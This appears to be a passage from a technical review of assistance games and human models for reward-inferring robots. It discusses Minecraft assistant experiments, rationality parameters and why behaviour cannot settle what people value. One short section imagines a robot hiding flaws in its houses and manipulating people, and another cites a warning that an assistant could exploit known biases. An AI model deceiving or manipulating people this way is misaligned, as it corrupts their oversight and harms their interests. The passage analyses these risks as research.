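Milli and Dragan doubt that a better model of how people teach is enough to repair a pragmatic robot. This is partly because, in their human data, the pragmatic robot's model predicted teachers better than the literal robot's did, yet the pragmatic robot inferred their goals slightly less well. They use a small example to prove that a model that predicts people better can lead to worse inferences about their goals.

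There are two possible goals, θ₁ and θ₂, and three possible actions, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The data are nine observations of a goal and an action:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In both model A and model B, a person with θ₁ chooses x₁ with probability 2/3 and x₂ with probability 1/3. A person with θ₂ chooses x₂ with probability 1/3 and x₃ with probability 2/3 in model A, and these probabilities are swapped in model B.

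Model A predicts the actions better but infers the goals worse. It gives the nine actions a joint probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times model B's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵. To infer the goals, the robot applies Bayes' rule with even prior odds. Under either model, x₁ proves θ₁ and x₃ proves θ₂, so only the three observations of x₂ matter. Model A gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after x₂, so it assigns the three true goals a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model B gives θ₁ a probability of 1/3 and θ₂ a probability of 2/3, so it assigns them (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148.

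However, the example depends on a wrong prior. The robot assumes that θ₁ and θ₂ are equally common, but θ₂ occurs twice as often. Model A matches the frequencies in the data exactly, while model B's error about x₂ happens to cancel the error in the prior. With the correct prior odds of one to two, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. A perfect human model with a correct prior gives the right probabilities, and no other model can do better on average.

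The claim still holds for imperfect models with a correct prior, and designers only ever have imperfect models. Suppose one model of people in the park correctly predicts that they keep to the left of the pavement but is slightly wrong about how often they use the grass. Another can't predict which side they keep to but is exactly right about the grass. The first may well predict people's paths better, but the second is better for learning whether the grass is allowed. A designer could choose the model that infers goals best, but Milli and Dragan note that inference is harder to optimise than prediction, because the score for each observation depends on the model's predictions under every possible goal.

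Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small error in the robot's model of the human can distort the reward it infers. In the worst case, if actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is a human policy arbitrarily close to the robot's model for which the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of its largest possible value. But the human in this case is biased at exactly the actions in the demonstrations, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

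Their more hopeful result assumes that both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that as the reward for chocolate rises, a person who has switched from vanilla to chocolate never switches back. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right measures how far the assumed policy π̃ is from the real policy π*, and c is larger when the policies are more strongly log-concave. As π̃ approaches π*, the bound on the error shrinks to zero. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's claim, because a better predictor lowers the bound without necessarily lowering the error itself. Some simple navigation problems also violate the assumption.

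### Robots that are easy to teach

Milli and Dragan propose focusing on how people teach robots. A simpler robot might be better than a cleverer one if people find the simpler one easier to teach. The second step of their proof supports this, since any improvement in how people teach a literal robot raises the payoff, even if the robot has no information about the improvement.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that showing people what a robot has learned can improve their teaching and increase their trust, when designers develop the learning method and the display together. Without such feedback, people judge whether a robot is learning by its outward behavior. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots, including some in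 which the robot learned nothing. Scripted gaze and responsive movements were enough to make people think the robot was learning, and they exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it. To be easy to teach, a robot therefore has to appear to be learning only when it actually is.

People can also learn how to teach a particular robot. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, asked 20 novices to teach a robot arm by rating eight of its possible movements. Half of them practised with the ideal rating displayed beside their own. This training improved the robot's learning by 89% on the practised skill, reaching a point, and by 70% on a new one, reaching a line. Some of what they had to learn was unintuitive, such as giving the largest movement the lowest rating even though it reached the target, because the robot's reward function penalised large movements.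 The researchers had also chosen the reward function that participants learned to convey, which made success easier to check than if participants had been conveying goals of their own.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to answer the way a learning algorithm's model of humans assumes they do. Participants compared pairs of routes through a grid. One group learned to prefer the route that collected more reward, and another learned to prefer the route closer to the best possible play. Both groups followed their rule more closely than untrained people did, but only the second group's answers led the algorithm to better reward functions. The first group's answers became more predictable under the algorithm's model but not more informative, the same gap between prediction and inference that Milli and Dragan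 describe.

The training did not always carry over to new tasks either. When participants moved to a different grid with different rewards, the first rule still influenced their answers but the second did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the second, harder rule and then a new task tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question took less effort and also helped, though not for every rule in every setting.

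### When a literal robot is sure of the wrong goal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use their own block game to respond to Milli and Dragan. In the game, nobody can correct a literal robot that is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. They see this as a reason to prefer a pragmatic robot, even one with an inaccurate model of people.

The two claims do not conflict, because Milli and Dragan's is about averages over everyone the robot might meet, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's is about what a particular person could get by choosing the right action. The block game also obeys the ranking theorem. When 20% of people want the wide shape, as the robot believes, the four pairs have success rates of 100%, 80%, 80% and 60%, in the order the theorem requires.

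The choice between the robots depends heavily on whether the designer trusts the prior. The theorem assumes that the robot's initial beliefs match how common each goal is. Suppose the robot believes 20% of people want the wide shape, but 50% actually do. The literal robot still builds the tall shape every time, so it is right only half the time. The pragmatic robot is right 75% of the time even if everyone is literal, because everyone who wants the wide shape starts at the side. This reverses the theorem's last inequality, because the literal robot is no longer a best response to the people it meets. In this game, the reversal happens whenever the robot believes that fewer than a third of people want the wide shape but more than a third do.

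A literal robot may recover if it gets several chances with the same person. Each time the human starts at the side, the robot's odds for the wide shape double. A robot that starts with odds of one to four reaches two to one on the third structure and builds it correctly. If it starts with only a 5% belief in the wide shape, it needs five structures. The early mistakes may be tolerable with blocks, but not in a task where the first mistake is serious or irreversible.

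The block game is a more serious problem for the proposal to make robots easy to teach. A literal robot that is sure enough of the tall shape does no better with a skilled teacher than with someone who ignores it, so training people would not help. A simple way of interpreting people makes a robot easier to teach only if its initial beliefs are weak enough for a person's actions to change what it does.

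## The view that robots should be fitted to people's measured limits

A designer can study how far ahead people think, how often they make mistakes and whether they teach, instead of assuming the answers. Laidlaw and colleagues record people at work, fit a model to the recordings, and train the robot to do as well as it can with that model. They therefore don't have to assume that the person has worked out their half of an equilibrium.

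This makes the human part of the robot's environment. If a person with goal θ follows a fixed policy πᴴ, the chance that the robot's action aᴿ leads to state s′ is

P(s′ | s, aᴿ; θ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summed over aᴴ

The robot then faces a POMDP in which only θ is hidden. The person no longer has to know the robot's prior, track its belief or predict its responses, because the designer has built the robot around what people already do. The designer has to gather the recordings, fit the policy and solve the POMDP, though only approximately if the task is large.

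A designer without recordings might train the robot with a copy of itself, which is called self-play. This worked very well for chess and Go, where the players' interests are opposed. In such games, a program that keeps improving against itself moves towards a policy that guarantees a certain result however the opponent plays. Self-play offers no such guarantee in cooperative games. A robot that practised the kitchen game with its own copy might learn that waiting means "sandwich", then meet a person who prepares bread instead. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the cooperative cooking video game Overcooked to show that a team's performance can collapse when a human replaces the copy.

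### Helping someone build a house

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The human sees the blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, placing and breaking blocks. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. An action earns 1 if it brings the structure closer to the blueprint and loses 1 if it moves it further away. About 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are possible, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

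PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. An assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places wrong blocks early in training, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues designed instead, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what follows from each move and what it is worth. An assistant knows neither, because it can't see the blueprint or tell what the human will do next, so AssistanceZero's network also learns to predict the goal and the human's next action. The search samples human actions from these predictions and averages the reward over possible goals:

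R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | h′), summed over θ

Here h is the history of play, and h′ is the history once both players have acted. Suppose the network puts a 70% probability on wood at some empty location and 30% on the location staying empty. Placing wood there gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so it is worth doing. In a test with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant, and reduced the human's place and break actions from 200 to 158.

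### Eight models of a builder

The assistant needs a human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared eight human models:

- Two models maximise reward and make no use of the recordings. One is AlphaZero. The other is PPO with some added randomness, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational builder.
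- Three models imitate, by learning to predict the recorded actions. This is called behaviour cloning, or BC. One learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions, and one from both.
- Three piKL models each combine one of the imitators with planning.

piKL searches ahead for actions that will get the house built, but it starts from the imitator's probabilities and pays a penalty for departing from them. This closely resembles the formula for bounded rationality that Zhu, Katt and Kaski use, with the default behaviour q learned from recordings. A single setting controls how much weight the imitator gets. With little weight, the simulated builder finished 60% of a house in five minutes, and with a lot it finished 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a setting in between that gave 44%, close to the 42% that people managed.

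| Human model | Prediction error, solo play | Prediction error, assisted play | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| BC, solo | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| BC, assisted | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| BC, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
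| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an error of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. An error of 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions.

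The imitators predict single actions best but build too slowly, probably because small errors lead them into situations that the recordings don't cover. Planning fixes this but makes the predictions slightly less accurate.

The imitators also have a memory of earlier play, which Laidlaw and colleagues leave out of their formal definition of the human. Without it, the error of the imitator trained on both kinds of session rose from 1.89 to 2.13. One reason may be that a few minutes of play reveal how skilled a builder is.

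### Every assistant with every builder

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models, then tested each assistant with all eight. The table shows how many blocks the simulated human placed or broke, so lower numbers mean the assistant helped more. Each row is the human model used in the test, and each column is the one the assistant trained with.

| Human in the test | No assistant | PPO | AlphaZero | BC, solo | BC, assisted | BC, both | piKL, solo | piKL, assisted | piKL, both |
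|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 389 | 401 | 434 | 537 | 507 | 529 | 444 | 429 | 450 |
| AlphaZero | 519 | 368 | 346 | 462 | 358 | 357 | 319 | 316 | 352 |
| BC, solo | 175 | 184 | 172 | 167 | 163 | 161 | 170 | 156 | 158 |
| BC, assisted | 191 | 187 | 186 | 168 | 156 | 159 | 177 | 156 | 168 |
| BC, both | 200 | 191 | 192 | 164 | 163 | 166 | 171 | 166 | 159 |
| piKL, solo | 237 | 229 | 209 | 200 | 192 | 199 | 181 | 183 | 182 |
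| piKL, assisted | 246 | 225 | 218 | 214 | 187 | 213 | 182 | 169 | 182 |
| piKL, both | 250 | 230 | 215 | 208 | 204 | 204 | 192 | 187 | 183 |
| Median | 241 | 227 | 212 | 204 | 190 | 201 | 181 | 176 | 182 |

The assistants that trained with reward maximisers saved the least work, and those that trained with piKL models saved the most. The median share of the house completed stayed between 84% and 89%, so the assistants didn't save work by leaving houses unfinished. The imitator trained on both kinds of session predicted people best but did not produce the best assistant, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning that better prediction can go with worse inference.

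Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the poor results to modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The results suggest two ways this could do harm. The reward maximisers finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people took ten, so an assistant that trained with them had little time to help and little left to do. They also built so efficiently that the assistant never learned to infer the blueprint from a person's slower, less orderly building. The mismatch between these models and real people can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant trained with the PPO builder did not help even that builder, and the AlphaZero builder got more help from two of the piKL-trained assistants than from the one that had trained with it.

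The comparison's medians favour assistants that trained on the 18 recordings, because six of the eight simulated humans come from those same recordings. The PPO builder's randomness was a training setting, not an estimate of how often people err. Both reward maximisers learned to build alone, which makes them literal humans. The experiment is therefore evidence against assuming an efficient literal human, but it doesn't test the pedagogic human that Fisac and colleagues propose.

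The piKL builder also teaches little, because it plans as though the assistant will do nothing. Any teaching it does must come from the recorded behaviour it imitates. The approach that worked best in Minecraft is thus fairly close to the literal robot that Milli and Dragan recommend, except that it uses measured human errors instead of assumed ones.

### Sixteen real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people try AssistanceZero, the assistant trained with the third piKL model. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human and 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant. They also needed significantly fewer actions with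 AssistanceZero than alone.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often broke the other wrong ones itself. This is good evidence that a robot fitted to a handful of people can help others with houses it has never seen, but it doesn't show how much of the success is due to the human model, because no participant worked with an assistant that had trained with a reward maximiser.

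### Estimating a person's bias while helping

A model fitted to a group may not suit anyone in it. The assistant in De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023) estimates each person's biases, as well as what the person wants, during the task. It mainly gives advice of the form "have you considered this?", which the person is free to ignore.

Their model of the person has two steps. The person first picks an action a by the Boltzmann rule, then switches to the recommended action a′ with probability

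1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · [Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a)]))

Here β₂ is the person's rationality in this second, easier choice, and Q̂ is the value the person calculates for an action from a possibly distorted picture of the task. The assistant keeps a joint belief about the reward and the distortion, and updates it whenever the person accepts or rejects advice.

One of their simulated tasks is planning a day trip from 100 places of interest. About half of the simulated people refuse to consider any place more than 500 metres from their current route, a form of anchoring. Suppose the assistant suggests a museum 600 metres away to someone who has a 50% chance of liking it, and the person says no. Suppose people without the bias accept a museum they would like 90% of the time and one they wouldn't like 10% of the time. An assistant that ignores the bias lowers its estimate that the person would like the museum to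 10%. An assistant that assumes a 50% chance of the bias lowers its estimate only to 37%. It can then suggest a café halfway to the museum, and if the person adds the café to the route, the museum is close enough for them to consider.

From the 18th interaction onward, the simulated people had significantly better trips than with any alternative, such as an assistant that watches for a while and then takes over. Versions that assumed everyone had the bias, or that no one had it, performed significantly worse after 11 interactions. In a second task, managing stock for a shop, advice raised the average reward from 123.7 to 185.5. A program that knew the true reward and made every decision itself earned 187.6.

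De Peuter and Kaski think better inference explains little of the advantage of advising over taking control, and they give more credit to people's ability to reject bad advice. The simulated people followed exactly the kind of model that the assistant assumed, so the experiments don't show what happens when someone has a bias the designer didn't think of. Even a designer who lists the right biases can't always tell a bias from a preference by behaviour alone. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken the person's control.

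This scheme could use other limits in place of anchoring, such as the thinking budget that Jacob and colleagues infer from people's moves. If a robot detects that someone looks only two steps ahead, it can recommend moves whose benefits come later than that.

### How rational, and at what

A simpler option is to keep the Boltzmann model and measure β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, argue that each kind of feedback needs its own β. Someone may be careful when comparing two routes on a screen and clumsy when steering a robot along one. They estimate β by asking people to pursue a known reward, then choosing the value that makes the responses most likely.

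If a designer can't measure β well, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low. Suppose a person picks an option that is one unit worse than the best. Under the true reward, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂), where β̂ is the robot's estimate of β. This upper bound is about 0.37 when β̂ = 1 and 0.00005 when β̂ = 10, so a robot that greatly overestimates β can nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake.

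Ghosal and colleagues also state that if the person never errs, the true reward is a most likely explanation at any β̂. But their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is wrong in simple cases. Say that tea is worth 1 to someone, coffee 0.9 and water 0, and they choose tea. At β̂ = 1, the choice has a 44% probability under the true values but 58% if coffee were worth 0. A low guess can therefore make the robot favor the wrong values even when the person chooses perfectly. Their simulations are better support for guessing low, since overestimating β did more damage in them than underestimating it.

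Fitting β also helped with some simulated people whose errors weren't random, such as those who gave too little weight to the future. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimist varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value measured on one task was a poor guide to the next.

In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult by making the controls prone to slip. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request, because the fitted β let it ask for comparisons when someone demonstrated badly.

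### People who are still finding out what they like

All of these methods assume that the person knows what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to learn this by experience. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. In each round of the paper's version, the human asks for an option, the robot picks that option or another one, and only the human sees the reward.

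Helping is easy if the human already knows the best option and only slips now and then. The robot can pick whatever the human has asked for most often. Let μ* be the average reward of the best option and f* the share of requests it gets, with μᵢ and fᵢ the same for option i. The expected loss, over all rounds together, is then at most

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)², summed over the other options

If two options differ in value by 0.3 and the human asks for the better one 80% of the time, this comes to 1.5, however long they continue.

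The same robot can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose a person's usual tea is always worth 0.5, and a new tea is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The person tries the new tea first, then always asks for whichever tea has been better on average so far. One time in five, the first cup is bad and the person goes back to the usual tea. If the robot settles ties in favour of the latest request, it takes this for a settled preference and serves the usual tea from then on. The person never learns that the new tea is better, and loses an average of 0.3 per cup.

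A robot that modelled the person's learning would sometimes serve the new tea regardless of what they asked for. It would do this less and less often but never stop. The person's estimate would then approach the truth, and their requests would change to match. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy works with anyone who most often asks for the option that has done best so far.

They also show that someone who learns badly alone can be easy to help. One example is a person who asks for the same option again after a reward of 1 and for a different one after a 0. If the options are two teas, one good 80% of the time and the other 50%, this person would, without help, keep choosing the worse tea in 29% of rounds indefinitely. But even though the person isn't trying to teach, the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each request, so it can learn as fast as if it saw the rewards itself.

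Lawrence Chan, the first author, later reassessed the work in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan still thinks the need to model people's learning was a real insight and considers it the main result, but now finds the advantage of informative humans fairly obvious. Chan also thinks the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and notes that the paper doesn't show how to build human learning into a practical algorithm. Chan would replace several of the theorems with a small application to real human data.

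### What fitting costs

The most immediate difficulty is collecting the human data. To fit πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the designer has to know θ for every recording, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues gave people blueprints and Ghosal and colleagues gave them reward functions. People who are assigned a goal know exactly what they are aiming for, so recordings of them can't show whether someone with only a rough idea of the house they want would build differently.

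For language-model assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using one language model to play a user with a written task, possibly after further training on real conversations, and another to judge whether the assistant has completed it. This would supply goals and behaviour with little effort, but the simulated user would need human limits. A user who explains the whole task clearly in the first message and never forgets anything would have the same flaw as the PPO builder.

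A fitted model also describes people as they were before they had the robot. The imitator trained on solo play predicted assisted play almost as well (2.15 compared with 2.11), so help from another player apparently did little at first to change how people built. But five people in 18 sessions had little time to adapt. Someone who used the assistant for months might start outlining roofs and leaving it to fill them in. The designer could collect new recordings and retrain, but the new robot might change people's behaviour again, and nothing guarantees that this cycle will end.

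A lost incentive to teach is harder to restore with more data. In Hadfield-Menell's lava example, the human picks at random among equally good routes because the robot ignores the choice. If a designer recorded people doing this, their routes would contain no information about lava, and the best response would be a robot that ignores routes. The human and robot would then stay in the bad equilibrium, even though the recordings were accurate.

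This problem is smaller where people's ordinary behaviour is already informative. The Minecraft participants could see that removing one wrong block led the assistant to remove others, which gave them a reason to correct it early. But a robot cannot learn from fitting alone what a signal means if nobody used that signal in the recordings.

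## The view that a limited human's choices cannot settle what they value

Every approach so far treats a person's choices as evidence of what the person wants. This fails when people want things they can't get by themselves. Suppose someone wants to solve a difficult puzzle but can't without a hint. The robot could give a hint for a small penalty. But it assumes people play optimally, so it expects anyone who wants the puzzle solved to solve it. When the person gives up, the robot concludes they didn't want it solved.

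Say the robot starts at even odds. It expects someone who doesn't want the puzzle solved to give up every time, and someone who does want it solved to give up by mistake 5% of the time. After the person gives up, the robot computes

P(wants it | gave up) = (0.5 · 0.05) / (0.5 · 0.05 + 0.5 · 1) ≈ 4.8%

If giving a hint subtracts 1 from the payoff, and solving the puzzle adds 10 for someone who wants it solved, the robot values the hint at 10 · 0.048 − 1 = −0.52 and withholds it. More evidence makes the mistake worse, because each further abandoned puzzle divides the odds by 20. After three puzzles, the robot puts the chance that the person wants them solved at about 1 in 8,000.

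The robot does much better if it also considers that someone might want the puzzle solved but be unable to solve it:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of giving up | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't want it solved | 50% | 100% | 65.6% |
| Wants it solved and can solve it | 25% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Wants it solved but can't | 25% | 100% | 32.8% |

The hint is now worth 10 · 0.344 − 1 = 2.44, so the robot gives it. The robot would give the hint even if it had initially given the third hypothesis a probability of only 4%.

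However, the person's failure still doesn't show whether they were unwilling or unable. The designer set the odds between those two explanations at two to one before the person gave up, and they will stay at two to one however many puzzles the person abandons. Giving the hint is a useful experiment, but interpreting the result requires the further assumption that people who use a hint to finish a puzzle want it finished, and someone might finish it just to be polite.

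### When the robot's actions shape the evidence

A robot can also create misleading evidence by choosing which options to show. Some people have circular preferences. Offered two options at a time, they pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose that such a person, offered all three, picks C half the time, B a third of the time and A a sixth of the time. The robot believes that A is worth 0 and that either B is worth 10 and C is worth 5, or the reverse. Because showing all three options carries a slightly higher penalty, the robot shows only B and C, sees the person pick B, and becomes confident that B is best. If it had shown all three, the person would most likely have picked C.

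Manipulation is more dangerous. Suppose a robot builds flawless houses 80% of the time and can always hide the flaws in the rest. It assumes that anyone who objected to hidden flaws would reject a house that had them. A real person can't see the flaws and approves the house, so the robot wrongly infers that people like being deceived.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* states the problem more generally. If the robot manipulates a person, they pursue goal θ′ instead of θ. The robot could describe this person as having a single compound goal, "θ if left alone, θ′ if manipulated". It would then seem only to be learning a goal that was fixed from the start, when it actually chooses the goal by deciding whether to manipulate. If it can earn 6 by serving θ and 9 by serving θ′, it will manipulate. Halving every reward under θ′ would reduce the 9 to 4.5 and reverse the decision, but the person would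 behave the same way, so their behaviour cannot show which scale is right. A reply to the post suggests modelling the person as having a hidden state of mind that the robot's actions can affect. The robot could then represent manipulation, but it would still need a way to recognise it.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that better data cannot solve this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot can observe only the policy, π = p(R). To make the robot's task as easy as possible, they assume it knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

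Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π whatever the reward is satisfies the equation. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

A robot in this position can't protect itself by being cautious. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible. For example, suppose one of two boxes is worth 1 and the other −1, and the robot doesn't know which is which. If it simply picks one, it risks losing 2 compared with the best choice. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no method guarantees a lower expected loss.

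Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair that reproduces π must contain enough information to generate π, which sets a minimum length. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum. Here are five explanations of the person with the puzzles:

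| Reward function | Planner | How a robot would help |
|---|---|---|
| Values solved puzzles | Tries to solve them but needs hints | Give hints |
| Values nothing | Behaves the same way whatever the reward | Anything is equally good |
| 1 for whatever this person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the most rewarding action | Leave the person's behaviour as it is |
| −1 for whatever this person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the least rewarding action | Make the person do something else |
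| Values unsolved puzzles | Works against its own reward, but needs hints to do so | Take the puzzles away |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, with or without hints, so no experiment on the person's behaviour can tell them apart. The last explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so its program is barely longer.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones in the middle of the table, because it has to specify the size of each bias. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. The results about program length also require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation had the shortest program.

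This ambiguity is much worse than the one that researchers already knew about. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* covers the older problem, in which the robot knows that the person plans well apart from Boltzmann-like noise. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour then fits every reward function of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

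The extra terms raise the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so they don't affect the choice between actions. A robot that infers r′ instead of r can still identify the best policy, at least until the environment changes. But if it is wrong about the planner, it may infer the opposite of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. Someone who could see Alice's mental procedure might be able to tell which one she has, but only if they knew what each part of the procedure represented.

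### What modest assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough for a robot to infer the rest from data. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone.

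One such assumption might be that people are a thousand times as likely to pursue what they want as to work against it. This practically eliminates the last explanation in the table. The assumption is reasonable, but no amount of behavioural data could correct it, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour and the robot's odds between them will stay at a thousand to one. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly assumed that people given a blueprint were trying to build that house.

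Designers can also assume that people have limits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) outlines a robot that expects people to fall short of the best available outcome because they lack information, carry out plans imperfectly or have limited reasoning ability. The robot models behaviour as a mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice, and doesn't assume that people correctly predict what others will do. This approach could account for the person who can't solve the puzzle, but it is only one possible model and hasn't been tested.

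A robot needs to distinguish a person's goals from their mistakes, because what counts as helping depends on that distinction. A sceptic might object that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much, since by the same reasoning physicists could never separate the laws of nature from the conditions in which the universe began. But if two theories separate these differently and predict the same events, an engineer can use either one, so the engineer, unlike the robot, doesn't need to know which separation is right.

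### How large the errors get

Even if the designer's assumptions are roughly right, the remaining errors can do damage. Hong and colleagues proved that tiny errors can be ruinous in the worst case, but that a smoothness condition, log-concavity, limits the damage.

An example from Hong and colleagues shows how the worst case arises. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and earns

a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

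so a low θ favours low numbers. The robot assumes Boltzmann choice. The real person fits this model except when θ is below 0.001, when they give a tiny range of numbers around 1 a billion times as much weight as the model does. If the robot sees the person choose 1, it infers that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0.

If the tiny range covers numbers within half a trillionth of 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and assumed policies is only about 0.006. But this person picks a number in that range only about once in 3,400 choices, so the robot will rarely see the misleading evidence. The theorem allows for this because it requires only that the observed number be the single most likely one, and when someone chooses from a continuous range, even the most likely number can be very rare.

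The smoothness condition excludes such people and some ordinary ones too. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A robot that sees the person go up has evidence for both low and high values of θ, and a slight error in its model of the person could lead it to infer the wrong one.

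For particular biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the model error itself. If a short-sighted person discounts the future at γ* and the robot assumes γ̃, then the average divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, γ̃ = 0.98 and γ* = 0.97, this comes to 500. In the paper's grid experiments, the squared error in the inferred reward can't exceed 9 anyway, so a bound this loose will rarely guarantee anything useful.

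The experiments are more reassuring. In three grids, simulated people could take a risky route past lava to a goal or stop at a closer, less valuable place. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew more slowly than the divergence between the people's real policies and the assumed ones.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, and the robot had to infer the pad's position from the program's flights. As the researchers changed the robot's human model from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation, the robot's error fell steadily. This is good evidence that an almost correct model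 can be good enough, but the test was easy because the robot already knew that the players were trying to land on a pad and had to infer only a single number, the pad's position.

These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The bound depends on how well the robot's model predicts people *given their true goal*, which a designer can't measure without knowing that goal. A model with the reward and planner both reversed fits all the recorded behaviour, but given the true goal it predicts the opposite, so its divergence is large and the bound provides no protection.

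### Which wrong models are tolerable

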